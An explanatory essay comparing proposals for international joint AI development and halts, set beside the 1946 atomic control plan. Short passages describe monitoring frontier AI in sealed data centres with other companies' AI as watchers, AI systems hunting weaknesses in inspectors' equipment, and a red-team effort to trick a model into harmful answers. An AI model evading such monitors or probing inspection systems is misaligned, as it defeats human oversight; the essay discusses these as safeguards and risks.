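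In the AI partnership's pilot phase, governments would promise to buy the next generation of chips, then build a computing cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. If that worked, they would repeat it with each new generation of chips, every year or two. Belfield would not ban private competitors, so any monopoly would depend on controlling the supply of chips. Chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Companies would get those chips once a better generation was available. Governments would probably need to compel or compensate the chip makers, who would have to turn away some of their richest customers.

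Belfield ranks this partnership against a private project and an American government project on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse, second to the American project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate. Feasibility deserves more than equal weight, because the partnership would have none of its other advantages if it never started.

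### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty in plain English. Its model is Intelsat, an international organisation that built and owned a worldwide system of communications satellites. In a companion report, Forethought argues that Intelsat is a closer precedent than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

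Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Forethought presumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder. Taiwan could still buy in as "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a discount if it provided chip factories.

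The eight allies would ideally form a group before bargaining with the United States. They could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chips or build a competitor. Public AI (2025) proposed such a competitor, an "Airbus for AI" that would bring together Europe, Canada, Japan and other countries, but not the United States or China. Belfield doubted that American allies in East Asia could carry out such a threat, because they rely on the United States for protection against China. Forethought answered that the threats may not need to be very credible, since the United States would keep control of most decisions anyway.

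Members would pay for the project in proportion to their shares, which also determine their votes.

| Shareholder | Share of the project | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Non-members have none |
| Later members and private investors | 23% | Countries only |

Members would agree to stop frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty sets the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit and about fifty times the computation Belfield attributes to GPT-4. A developer would need the project's approval to train a model above the threshold, and would have to accept checks that the model was not becoming able to automate much of AI research. The project could also change the threshold. Some very large private models might therefore remain legal. But a general-purpose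 model that writes good software is also useful for AI research, so inspectors could find it hard to approve one ability and refuse the other.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would own the models and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as the companies would otherwise attempt. Companies could also buy shares, which would entitle them to profits but not votes.

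This project would at first speed up AI development, whereas MAGIC was meant to proceed slowly from the start. Forethought accepts this drawback because a large lead would let the project slow down later, when AI systems had begun to improve AI and researchers most needed time. If training compute kept growing about tenfold a year, a training run ten times as large as anyone else's would give the project about a year's lead, and one three times as large would give it about six months. Forethought thinks that pauses of even a few months could be hugely valuable. However, it expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and doubts that governments would readily pay for one ten times that size. It would therefore like the project to start fairly soon.

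### A vote on releasing a model

Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include choosing the company that builds AGI, deploying a model, releasing its weights and deciding whether a country is in good standing.

Suppose the United States wants to deploy a finished model, but Germany, Japan, Canada and the Netherlands want six more months of tests. The other four founding allies, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea, side with the United States, as do all the countries that joined later. The United States holds 52% of the project, the four allies on its side hold 7.5% (all eight allies have equal shares), and the later members hold 11%. Together they have 70.5%, which is more than two-thirds even if shares without votes count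 towards the total. But only five of the nine founders agree, and the rule requires six. The project cannot deploy the model until one of the four objectors changes its mind.

The draft treaty omits the second condition, so the United States would win this vote. If the shares of companies and the 10% set aside for countries in good standing carried no votes, only 78 points would remain. America's 52 would be exactly two-thirds of those, enough to make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. Forethought warns that it is almost certainly wrong on many specifics, so the omission may be an oversight, but it would remove most of the allies' power.

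The United States always has more than half the votes, so even under the stricter rule the allies could block American proposals but not pass their own over American opposition. They could not, for example, order the company to stop a training run if the United States objected. The project might also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and neither version of the rule clearly makes that a major decision.

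### Split keys and kill switches

Half of the project's computers would be in the United States, where the government could seize them regardless of the project's voting rules. Forethought therefore proposes encrypting the model weights and dividing the key among the nine founders, so that at least six must consent before anyone can unlock them.

It suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, and six points determine a curve described by a fifth-degree equation. The project would choose a random curve of that kind whose value at zero is the secret key. Each government would receive a different point on the curve. Any six governments could combine their points to work out the curve and find the key. With only five points, every possible key would remain equally likely.

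The split key protects the weights only in storage, because a model normally has to be unlocked before it can run. Once the model was running in an American data centre, the chips themselves would have to prevent copying. Forethought also proposes kill switches for the data centres, accessible to the leaders of all the founding members, but concedes that the United States might refuse. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another edition of the text, suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. If the United States owned half the chips, it would still have plenty to continue alone with a copied model after the other founders destroyed theirs.

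The draft treaty includes neither the split key nor the kill switches, although they would do more than the voting rules to restrain a government willing to break its commitments.

### What outsiders would receive

A non-member would be in good standing if it had verifiably not tried to train a model above the limit without permission and had not attacked a member, including by cyberattack. Such a country could buy access to some of the models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty or persecute people in its territory. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

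Countries in good standing would also share 10% of the equity, half of it divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, India, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, would receive about 0.9% of the project, roughly a sixtieth of the American share. Only members could buy the most advanced chips. Forethought calls the arrangement unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give several governments some control over AGI.

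Forethought compares its coalition with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Advantages of the coalition | Disadvantages of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | Limits on any one country's power; more legitimacy; wider sharing of benefits; possibly a larger lead | More bureaucracy; more governments that could leak secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | A monopoly is more likely, which could reduce racing; better security | Concentrated power; less innovation |
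| A UN-led project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; no Security Council deadlock | Less legitimacy; China is less likely to join, which could lead to racing or conflict |

The paper tentatively prefers the coalition to all three alternatives, but that preference has since weakened. AI that improves its own software may accelerate progress less than first feared, and companies may make AI follow human intentions simply because customers want that. Either would strengthen the case for regulated companies by reducing the need for a monopoly with time to pause.

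How a coalition compares with a purely American project depends on how much control Washington actually gives up. Forethought thinks an American government would be most willing to support a coalition if it believed that AI was about to improve itself explosively. But that belief would also give it the strongest reason to keep AGI to itself. An agreement may be easier to reach earlier, while Washington still sees allied money and chips as more valuable than sole control.

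### Laboratories for dangerous viruses

The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, treated joint development as a problem of containment. In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) asked how such a lab might work if countries decided to cooperate ambitiously on AI safety and security. The news site PYMNTS summarised the paper in October 2025.

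Cass-Beggs and colleagues compare the advantages and disadvantages of a shared laboratory and a domestic "AGI Manhattan Project". They draw on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous viruses, for the shared laboratory's operating rules and decision-making. The laboratory would have to keep sensitive research from leaking. It would also need plans for identifying and responding to global security threats from advanced AI, so its work would extend beyond its own models.

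Biosafety laboratories are a useful precedent for containing something dangerous. They are a much weaker precedent for who should own such an institution, since many countries run their own laboratories and no treaty reserves the work to one body. They also guard mainly against accidents, whereas an AGI laboratory would have to resist foreign intelligence services, and a thief could copy its most dangerous product without physically removing anything.

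None of these plans relies on the atomic proposal of 1946. Neither Belfield nor Forethought mentions it in their designs, and PYMNTS reports only two precedents from the Canadian paper, biosafety laboratories and the Manhattan Project. Belfield comes closest in a footnote about President Eisenhower's later proposal for an international "nuclear bank" to hold fissile material. He cites it because his partnership might train models centrally and send them to licensed organisations in member countries, much as an enrichment plant sends fuel to power stations. He discusses the Manhattan Project as an example of extreme secrecy. The Acheson–Lilienthal report would have been an awkward model for a coalition of allies, because its monopoly required the Soviet Union to take part.

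### Whether allies would restrain Washington

Forethought gives two reasons to expect a coalition of democracies to resist dictatorship better than a single democracy would. First, each member would fear that another might dominate it, so all would insist on checks. Second, few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so even if one member elected a leader who did, most of the others probably would not.

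The second reason would be strong if the leaders were independent of one another, but they would not be. The allies need American protection, a president could put pressure on all eight at once, and political movements spread between democracies. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 10% chance of electing a leader who would abuse AGI. A project that the United States ran alone would then have a 10% chance of being controlled by such a leader. If the leaders were independent, the chance that at least six of the nine founders, enough to unlock the weights, had such leaders at the same time would be less than one in 10,000. The true risk would lie somewhere between these two figures, and might be much closer to 10%.

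These checks would make it harder for one member government to dominate the others, but they would do less to stop the members from jointly dominating everyone else. A Japanese government has a strong reason to stop the United States from using AGI against Japan. It has less reason to object to a use that benefits all nine founders at the expense of other countries. Fewer than one in ten of the world's people live in the nine founding countries, and the rest would depend on the members' promises.

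Belfield's partnership has weaker checks. He argues that it would be less prone to misuse partly because it would have several decision-makers, yet he expects the American government to make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. He thinks votes would risk deadlock or a defeat that the American government would not accept. The allies could object or threaten to leave, but that threat would be much weaker once the project had built AGI on American soil and no longer needed new Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips every year or two. His better argument is that the American government would have to explain its plans to more people. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid its budget from Congress and even from the vice president, which would be harder to do in a project with several governments and companies as investors.

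More participants would also mean more possible spies. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. But Belfield also notes that several of the other spies were American, so excluding allies would not have kept the secret.

Belfield acknowledges that his proposed partnership might reduce about four leading Western projects to one. He argues that rising costs are already concentrating AI in a few companies. That is a fair point, but four companies can still expose one another's mistakes and offer customers a choice. If a single project misused its power, only governments with a stake in its success could restrain it.

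### Racing with China outside

A coalition would end racing between the companies that joined it. How much it would slow the race with China depends on how far behind China is. In the racing model described earlier, if two American firms have speeds of 0.8 and 0.7, the faster one can reach a safety level just under 0.1. If they merge and keep the higher speed, and their nearest rival is a Chinese project with a speed of 0.6, they can raise their safety level to just under 0.2. If pooling their chips and staff increases their speed to 0.9, they can reach 0.3. Even then, the model implies about a 70% probability of disaster. If the Chinese project also had a speed of 0.7, the merger would improve safety only if it made the coalition faster.

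The coalition might also make China try harder. Belfield's partnership would extend the export controls that already keep the best chips from Chinese developers, and he expects China to object. He thinks a rival that could not win the race would have three choices: accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten escalating action such as cyberattacks or strikes. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* also warns that rivals might threaten sabotage if one country were about to acquire superintelligence. So although the coalition's lead gives it time for safety tests, China could see that lead as a reason to attack before the tests are finished.

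Belfield thinks allies would reduce this danger, because no president could easily persuade several governments and companies to join a surprise attack in secret. The partnership could also show China the results of some safety tests and might eventually admit inspectors. These steps could calm fears of a sudden attack, but the partnership would still be designed to keep China permanently behind, which might worry China just as much.

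Forethought hopes to give China a reason to stop racing. China could stay outside in good standing, with access to models and part of the profits, or buy shares and become a voting member. In either case it would have to stop unapproved frontier training, while the United States kept a majority of the votes and half the computers. Members could also revoke China's good standing with two-thirds of the votes. The threat of losing AI-related trade would put less pressure on China than on most countries, because export controls already deny it the best chips and it has its own AI companies.

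Forethought's terms would suit a country with little prospect of building AGI. China would accept them only if it expected to lose the race and trusted the winners to keep their promises, or if it feared AGI more than American control. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, proposed instead that the United States and China jointly back one laboratory.

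## 2025 to 2026: joint development after a halt

Belfield and Forethought want a group of states to start building advanced AI together as soon as they can. Other authors want states to stop or limit frontier AI first and leave joint development for later. Miotti's 2026 call for a prohibition includes no later stage of development. Several other plans describe how development might resume, but they differ on who should do it.

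### What would end a halt

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft agreement for a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) list joint projects such as MAGIC and Brundage's merger among the alternatives. They prefer a halt, possibly lasting decades, because nobody knows how to make a very advanced AI share human values, and giving an international body a monopoly would end the race without solving that problem.

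They leave the terms for resuming development open, but suggest that these might include:

- a field of alignment research that has been solving its problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a "globally-monitored AI development project" that proceeds with due caution.

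Governments could add their own conditions, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power. Only the last item on the list concerns who would build AGI, and a globally monitored project need not be jointly owned. International inspectors could also monitor a national laboratory or a company, so the halt might end with either an exclusive developer or a strict inspectorate.

The halt might also end before anyone has met the conditions. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders who suspect a secret project may have to choose between letting that project build superintelligence first and abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

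### A global project as the way out

Finke examined exit more closely in July 2026. He looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had done its job. Their exit terms mostly cover members that want to leave early. He then imagined an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap training compute, with a few weaker states outside it, and asked what conditions should be met before the members raised the cap.

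He rated each possible condition on four qualities. An accurate condition tracks the real danger, and a verifiable one leaves no doubt about whether the members have met it. He also asked how much freedom it would leave to governments and whether similar conditions had worked before. These are his ratings for four of the seven options:

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
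|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences have advanced far enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The case for a global project is again that it would avoid a race, which companies would resume if the members lifted the cap for everyone. Finke therefore considers lifting it for one unified project only, which could strike its own balance between safety and speed and would give more governments a say. Everyone else would stay under the original limit, which would make the project an exclusive developer. The members could also keep restricting the project itself.

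His ratings point to the main weakness of this condition. Anyone can check whether a global project exists, but its existence doesn't make AI safe. The members would meet the condition as soon as the laboratory opened, even if its researchers had made no progress on alignment. As Finke says, the project would still need rules about when to proceed and when to stop, although it could work them out under much better circumstances.

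He also names two political drawbacks. The project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation, and if it succeeded, it might become powerful compared with any single member. Few governments normally try to create such a body, so the members might never meet the condition, and the cap could outlast the danger. If the treaty required a particular state to take part, that state could keep the cap in place by staying out. Finke puts China about seven months behind the United States. If the treaty required both to join, China could stay out while its chip industry caught up, and American companies would have to wait.

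Finke does not include a global project in his final recommendation. He proposes a five-year cap, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the members can't agree on them by the deadline, they may extend the cap by two years or let the agreement end. A member could also leave at four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took roughly that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one.

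If the treaty requires a global project, a government that refuses to cooperate prolongs the cap, whereas under Finke's proposal a government that wants to race again can block the new conditions, refuse an extension and wait for the treaty to expire. A cap alone could also become much weaker over five years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit after five years would produce a model that today would take about 240 times the limit to train.

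Better safety research is the most accurate of the four conditions in the table, but someone would have to test for it. In one trial Finke describes, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to trick an AI system into giving harmful answers, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such a method within five days. A treaty that relied on the first trial would have raised the cap too soon.

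### Plan A

The most detailed plan of this kind, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also dates from July 2026. It describes, year by year, a future in which the American government makes good decisions about AI. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who also led *AI 2027*, a well-known earlier scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040* illustrates a set of policies called Plan A, which the AI Futures Project is recommending to governments rather than predicting they will adopt.

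ITmedia's *A US–China Agreement Is Needed to Avoid AI-Driven Ruin*, an article in Japanese, gives the timetable:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop developing new models. People can go on using the existing ones.
2. By 2030 most of the world's states have joined a consortium to manage AI development.
3. From 2030 to 2035 companies build stronger models in stages, up to the level of the best human experts.
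4. From 2035 to 2039 the limit stays where it is while researchers learn how to train honest AI systems and check that they are safe.
5. From 2040 the consortium relaxes the rules, and AI systems that have passed the checks help to verify their successors.

The halt on new models is therefore only the first part of a longer slowdown. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in about 2030.

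The two governments do not have to trust each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, they would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which come from a handful of factories. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, and move them to licensed sites that the other side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of the existing chips.

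If the world had ten million advanced chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, which is 50% more than LAION wanted for its whole supercomputing centre. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme with that share of the chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Its whole timetable depends on this estimate, because the consortium has to finish before a hidden rival could.

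Astral Codex Ten gives two more reasons not to wait too long. First, agreements between rivals tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years. Second, as chips and algorithms improve, an ordinary university computer might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, at which point inspectors could not find every site. Plan A takes about eleven years from the agreement to superintelligence, compared with five to seven years under Finke's cap and possibly decades under MIRI's halt.

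### Why Plan A keeps many companies

Plan A has an international consortium but no international laboratory. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba would keep training and selling models. They would work in monitored data centres under a shared ceiling on capability, which the United States and China would raise at the same pace. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the plan also has no single global regulator, and each country would regulate its own companies.

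The main reason is a fear of concentrated power. The AI Futures Project expects that if a company wins the current race and aligns its AI, a very small group, or even one person, will control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. An international laboratory would answer to more governments than a company does, but it would still be the only organisation with such an army. Plan A is meant to avoid having a sole owner. It would open up research so that dozens of companies around the world could catch up with the leaders, and spread computing power and robot factories to other countries so that no single state or company could monopolise them.

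Having several developers also helps with safety. In the scenario, each company's most capable systems run inside sealed data centres. Their outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices as they leave. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor the models and report anything suspicious to people. A single laboratory could also use one model to monitor another, but two models trained in the same way might share the same faults.

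As under an inspectorate, the shared ceiling would ease the pressure to race only if nobody could cheat unnoticed. Plan A would therefore make the research public. The unofficial *Executive summary* by hardlyworking1 calls this "Total Research Transparency" the linchpin of the plan. All frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

MAGIC, by contrast, would have vetted its findings before sharing them, in case they leaked. Plan A can be more open because it relies on controlling chips, and a country that knows the best algorithms still can't train a frontier model without them. But every published improvement would also help whoever holds the hidden 1.5%. In the scenario, the consortium tries to limit this by steering companies away from better algorithms and towards larger training runs, which inspectors can see.

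The United States and China would have nearly all the authority. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as observers that hardly vote. These countries would follow the rules in return for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Many governments might accept these terms, since most have no frontier AI of their own to give up.

Even with equally capable AI, the United States and China might not stay equally powerful for long. In the scenario, AI does about 85% of all work by 2035, and the economy roughly doubles each year. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase about ninefold in ten years. China might then fear defeat even though both sides had kept to the ceiling. Plan A therefore confines the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties can monitor,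 and the treaty's focus gradually shifts from computers to factories.

Around 2040, once people are very sure that AI systems share their values, governments give these systems the final say over nuclear weapons and other ultimate levers of power, while elected and party leaders continue to make everyday policy. This is meant to stop anyone from breaking the deal by force. AI would also protect the later steps to superintelligence, and a mistake about alignment at that point could be impossible to reverse. Astral Codex Ten adds that if the systems then want until 2100 to be certain that superintelligence is safe, people should give them that time.

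### Data centres within a rival's reach

Inspectors can report that a state has broken the agreement, but they can't stop it. For enforcement, Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side puts its data centres where the other can destroy them. The scenario's examples, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, are Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

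If China expelled the inspectors and began to train a model far above the ceiling, the United States could destroy the Chinese machines in Canada before the training ended. China could then destroy the American machines in Mongolia, leaving neither side with a lead and setting back AI development for both. If each government expects this, neither has much reason to cheat. The strategic balance of 1946 also used location as a safeguard, but it was meant to leave other states with their own plants after a seizure, whereas Plan A is meant to leave no one with usable machines.

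Before it used bombs, a government could take the milder step of halting the chips themselves. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan would eventually put software on the chips that lets either China or the United States halt them at any time. The plan's other hardware rules are closer to ordinary regulation. Factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, much as American drug makers and pharmacies do for addictive medicines, although drug regulation doesn't let a foreign government shut down an American pharmacy.

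In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought doubts that the threat would work quickly enough. By the mid-2030s a state that broke the deal might have millions of expert-level AI systems, so even a few days' delay could be fatal. The state could secretly disable the shutdown software beforehand, disrupt its opponent's armed forces and fly in troops to defend the data centres. It could also use its AI systems to search for weaknesses in the inspectors' equipment. Forethought suggests guardrails to stop AI everywhere from searching for such weaknesses, and a rule keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres and from the countries around those centres.

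That rule would require the United States to leave some of its most valuable property next to China with no troops near enough to protect it, and the host countries would have to agree. Friedman objects that the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with their own interests, and argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would bargain hard over their part in the chip supply. He also doubts that vulnerable machines would make anyone feel secure. In a crisis, a government that expects to lose its data centres might well strike first.

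Most disputes would be less clear than a state expelling inspectors. One side might think a new training method was too risky while the other thought it harmless. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan offers too few options between argument and destruction in such cases, and asks whether it amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The essay also argues that there is no reason to expect wise decisions from a procedure that weights states by their bargaining power. Voting rules and a court would not compel a superpower, but they could settle smaller disagreements before either government felt it had to choose between giving way and attacking. The joint laboratories have an advantage here because their members would at least have a board on which to argue.

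### An organisation that controls the chips

The International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, proposed in 2026 as a development of MAGIC, would bring most frontier computing power into a few shared facilities. Its members would set limits on what AI could do outside those facilities and adjust them over time. AI that exceeded the limits would have to be built and run inside the monitored system, so the organisation would have a monopoly on the facilities for frontier work, even if several teams did the work.

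The proposal recommends streamlined decision-making for the early years, modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which in the 1950s placed the coal and steel industries of six countries, including France and West Germany, under a common authority whose decisions bound them all. The model suits a body that may have to halt a training run within hours. It is less reassuring as a safeguard, because a small executive that can act quickly for every member can also misuse that power.

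Member states would therefore keep their own means of stopping the work. The idea comes from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an earlier theory of deterrence which holds that great powers will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to dominate them. In the new version, every member could watch the facilities. The organisation could stop dangerous work by cutting off access to its chips and models. If the organisation itself were the danger, the members could use off-switches they held collectively, and in an extreme case a state could intervene alone.

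This offers smaller members more protection than Forethought's coalition, with its American majority. It also makes the machines easier to stop than to keep running. A government losing an argument inside the organisation could claim the work had become dangerous and threaten to intervene. The members would need to agree beforehand on what counts as an emergency, and would probably find that as hard as Finke found defining safety.

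The case for going further than Plan A is that inspecting computers may not be enough. Even if two states have equally good AI, each has a reason to hand over more of its economy and army to AI than the other does. Robots that build cars can later build weapons, and a highly automated factory employs few people who might reveal the change. According to the proposal, an organisation that holds the chips can see what AI systems are doing with them and can slow everyone down together. To do this, it would have to monitor a large part of the world's economic activity, a much wider task than supervising a laboratory.

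France, Britain and the European Union could start the organisation without waiting for the United States or China. They would form a coalition open to any country and announce in advance, in terms kept somewhat vague on purpose, what kinds of AI development they would regard as a threat to their survival. According to the proposal, such warnings would change opinion in countries that hold out, because a state facing permanent domination might consider even nuclear escalation. But the warnings might instead convince the United States or China that it had to finish developing AGI before anyone could act. France and Britain have nuclear weapons, but a rival would find it hard to believe they would use them over a data centre, and the threat would be dangerous if the rival did believe it.

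### Where governments stood in late 2026

Researchers and campaigners wrote all of these plans, and no government has adopted any of them. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for a halt did not exist, and Finke wrote that efforts to reach an agreement were still at a very early stage in mid-2026. He also noted that the head of Anthropic, like Hassabis, had favoured slower development at Davos that January but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible.

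The official initiative closest to joint development appears to be Chinese. In June 2026 China's top diplomat said that Beijing was "accelerating the establishment of a global AI cooperation organization", according to a CNBC report cited in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. Cooperation could mean common standards, technical help for poorer countries or shared access to models. The phrase does not commit China to a halt or to building frontier AI with the United States. The guardrails that Trump said he had discussed with Xi in May would restrict AI but would not create an organization to build it. The European Commission wants to pool research, but among European countries and mainly to make them more competitive.

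As of December 2026, no government appears to have proposed developing frontier AI jointly with its main rivals. The United States has the most to lose from such a project. Astral Codex Ten expects China to accept Plan A partly because China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. An American president might refuse because the United States is ahead, and the scenario avoids this problem by assuming a wise president. Its supporters hope that a frightening event will change Washington's view, and they want a finished plan to be available when that happens.

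## The AI proposals set beside the 1946 design

Two of the six main proposals for joint or jointly controlled AI development mention the Baruch Plan, but neither mentions Acheson, Lilienthal or the Atomic Development Authority.

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, the forerunner of the coalition for a "Baruch Plan for AI", calls the 1946 plan the "most appropriate inspiration" for its Lab. It describes the plan in one sentence, as a multinational consortium that would have centralised nuclear research and development. This is more accurate than Guerreschi's articles, in which he describes a plan for national programmes to build the plants under licence. In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, he also credits a report by Oppenheimer and others as the basis of Baruch's proposal.

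Brundage brings up the Baruch Plan only to answer readers who expect his proposed merger of AI developers to fail in the same way. He says the 1946 plan would have controlled or inspected all nuclear fission, while his own project covers only frontier AI. The consultants of 1946 also wanted their monopoly to be as narrow as safety allowed. However, the Authority would have licensed and visited the safer reactors outside that monopoly, whereas Brundage leaves smaller AI systems to other rules.

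The MAGIC paper by Hausenloy and colleagues contains none of the four names, even in its references. The names are also missing from the main text of Forethought's proposal, the summary of the proposed International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (the "compute organisation" below) and the introduction to the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

| | Names the 1946 plan? | Sole right to develop? | Key material | Sites | Research left to others | Overseeing body | Order of transition |
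|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority of 1946 | – | Yes, for dangerous work | The Authority owns ore, plants and fuel, and leases out denatured fuel | Many, balanced among nations | Nearly all of it | A UN organ | Ore, then plants, then weapons research |
| MAGIC | No | Yes, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Companies keep their chips, under a cap | One, perhaps in Singapore, or fewer than ten laboratories | Narrow AI, smaller models, basic safety research | Not specified | National bans, then a treaty and the consortium |
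| Baruch-Plan coalition's Lab | Yes, as its chief inspiration | No | Companies contribute part of their intellectual property | Not specified | Partner companies still build models | Member states and citizens | Seven early members, then others, perhaps a merger with the superpowers |
| Brundage's CERN | Yes, in reply to an objection | Undecided | Members contribute chips in steps | One or several | Smaller systems, and outside study of the strongest | Member votes, some by randomly chosen people | Security, safety, capability, distribution |
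| Forethought's project | No | Yes, above 10²⁷ FLOP, unless it approves a run | The project owns the models, and members may buy chips | Founding countries, half in the US | Smaller models and approved large ones | A board of the main investor states | Allies unite, the US joins, others follow |
| Compute organisation | No | Yes, above a movable limit | The organisation controls most frontier chips | One or very few, in remote areas | Work below the limit | Member states and a parliament | Willing states first, then the leading powers |
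| Plan A | Not in its introduction | No | Owners keep registered chips | Many, within a rival's reach | All of it, in public | The US and China | A halt, slow growth, then superintelligence |

### One site or many

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* presents the strategic balance partly as protection in case the United Nations or the Authority itself collapsed, since each major power would still have a plant within its borders.

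Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a single site for MAGIC because they are mainly worried about theft and leaks. One building needs only one set of guards, cameras and biometric locks. *5 plan a scenarios*, a LessWrong post about alternatives to Plan A, points out that a shared site would also be easy for members to monitor. However, the post says that choosing the location would cause trouble, because physical control of the only site would be so valuable, and that the site would be a single point of failure if an AI system there turned out to have the wrong goals.

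Spreading the work across many sites gives a government less reason to seize any one of them by force, but it gives thieves more places to try. The consultants thought seizure was the worse risk. They could accept more sites partly because a thief who stole some plutonium would have only that amount, whereas a thief who copied a model's weights at any one site would have the whole model.

MAGIC's alternative version, a network of fewer than ten laboratories, looks more like the 1946 arrangement. But Hausenloy and colleagues suggest it for scientific variety, and each laboratory would follow its own line of research, so the laboratories would not be interchangeable the way two separation plants are. If one produced a much stronger model than the others, its host country would have an advantage that the rest could not match by seizing the laboratories they host. Keeping a balance would require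 a copy of the best model at every site, and the model could then be stolen from any of them.

Forethought's proposal would spread data centres among states to guard against a takeover, but half the computers would be in the United States. If the eight other founders divided the rest equally, each would host one-sixteenth of the total, an eighth of the American amount, so no ally could balance the United States alone. The draft treaty doesn't guarantee even this spread, because it allows the second half to go to a single country.

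The compute organisation would instead put its few facilities far from cities, so that states could bomb them in an emergency without killing many people. But it would start with existing large data centres, whose locations were not chosen for that purpose. Many of these are in the United States, so the country that already leads would host much of the shared system until the chips were moved, which would take time.

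Negotiators might find it easier to agree on sites for AI laboratories than for reactors in 1946. A reactor's heat or electricity was useful mainly to the country around it, so states would have competed for plants on economic as well as military grounds. Because an AI model can serve customers on another continent, a government that insisted on hosting a laboratory would have a weaker economic reason for doing so, and other governments could reasonably ask about its other motives.

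### What happens when the host seizes the site

Suppose the Authority runs separation plants in five countries, and the government of one of them sends in its army. The token guard cannot stop the soldiers from seizing a large plant, but the stocks there are small and mostly too dilute for a bomb. The government would still have to convert the plant, find people to run it and produce enough material for several weapons. The consultants estimated that this would take at least a year.

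The other four governments know about the seizure within hours. They can try to reverse it with sanctions or troops. If that fails, they can take over the plants on their own territory, perhaps a few weeks after the first government did. A year later, all five may be close to having a militarily useful number of bombs. The strategic balance could limit the aggressor's lead to a few weeks and deny it a victory, but the Authority would have lost its monopoly and the five governments would be in an arms race.

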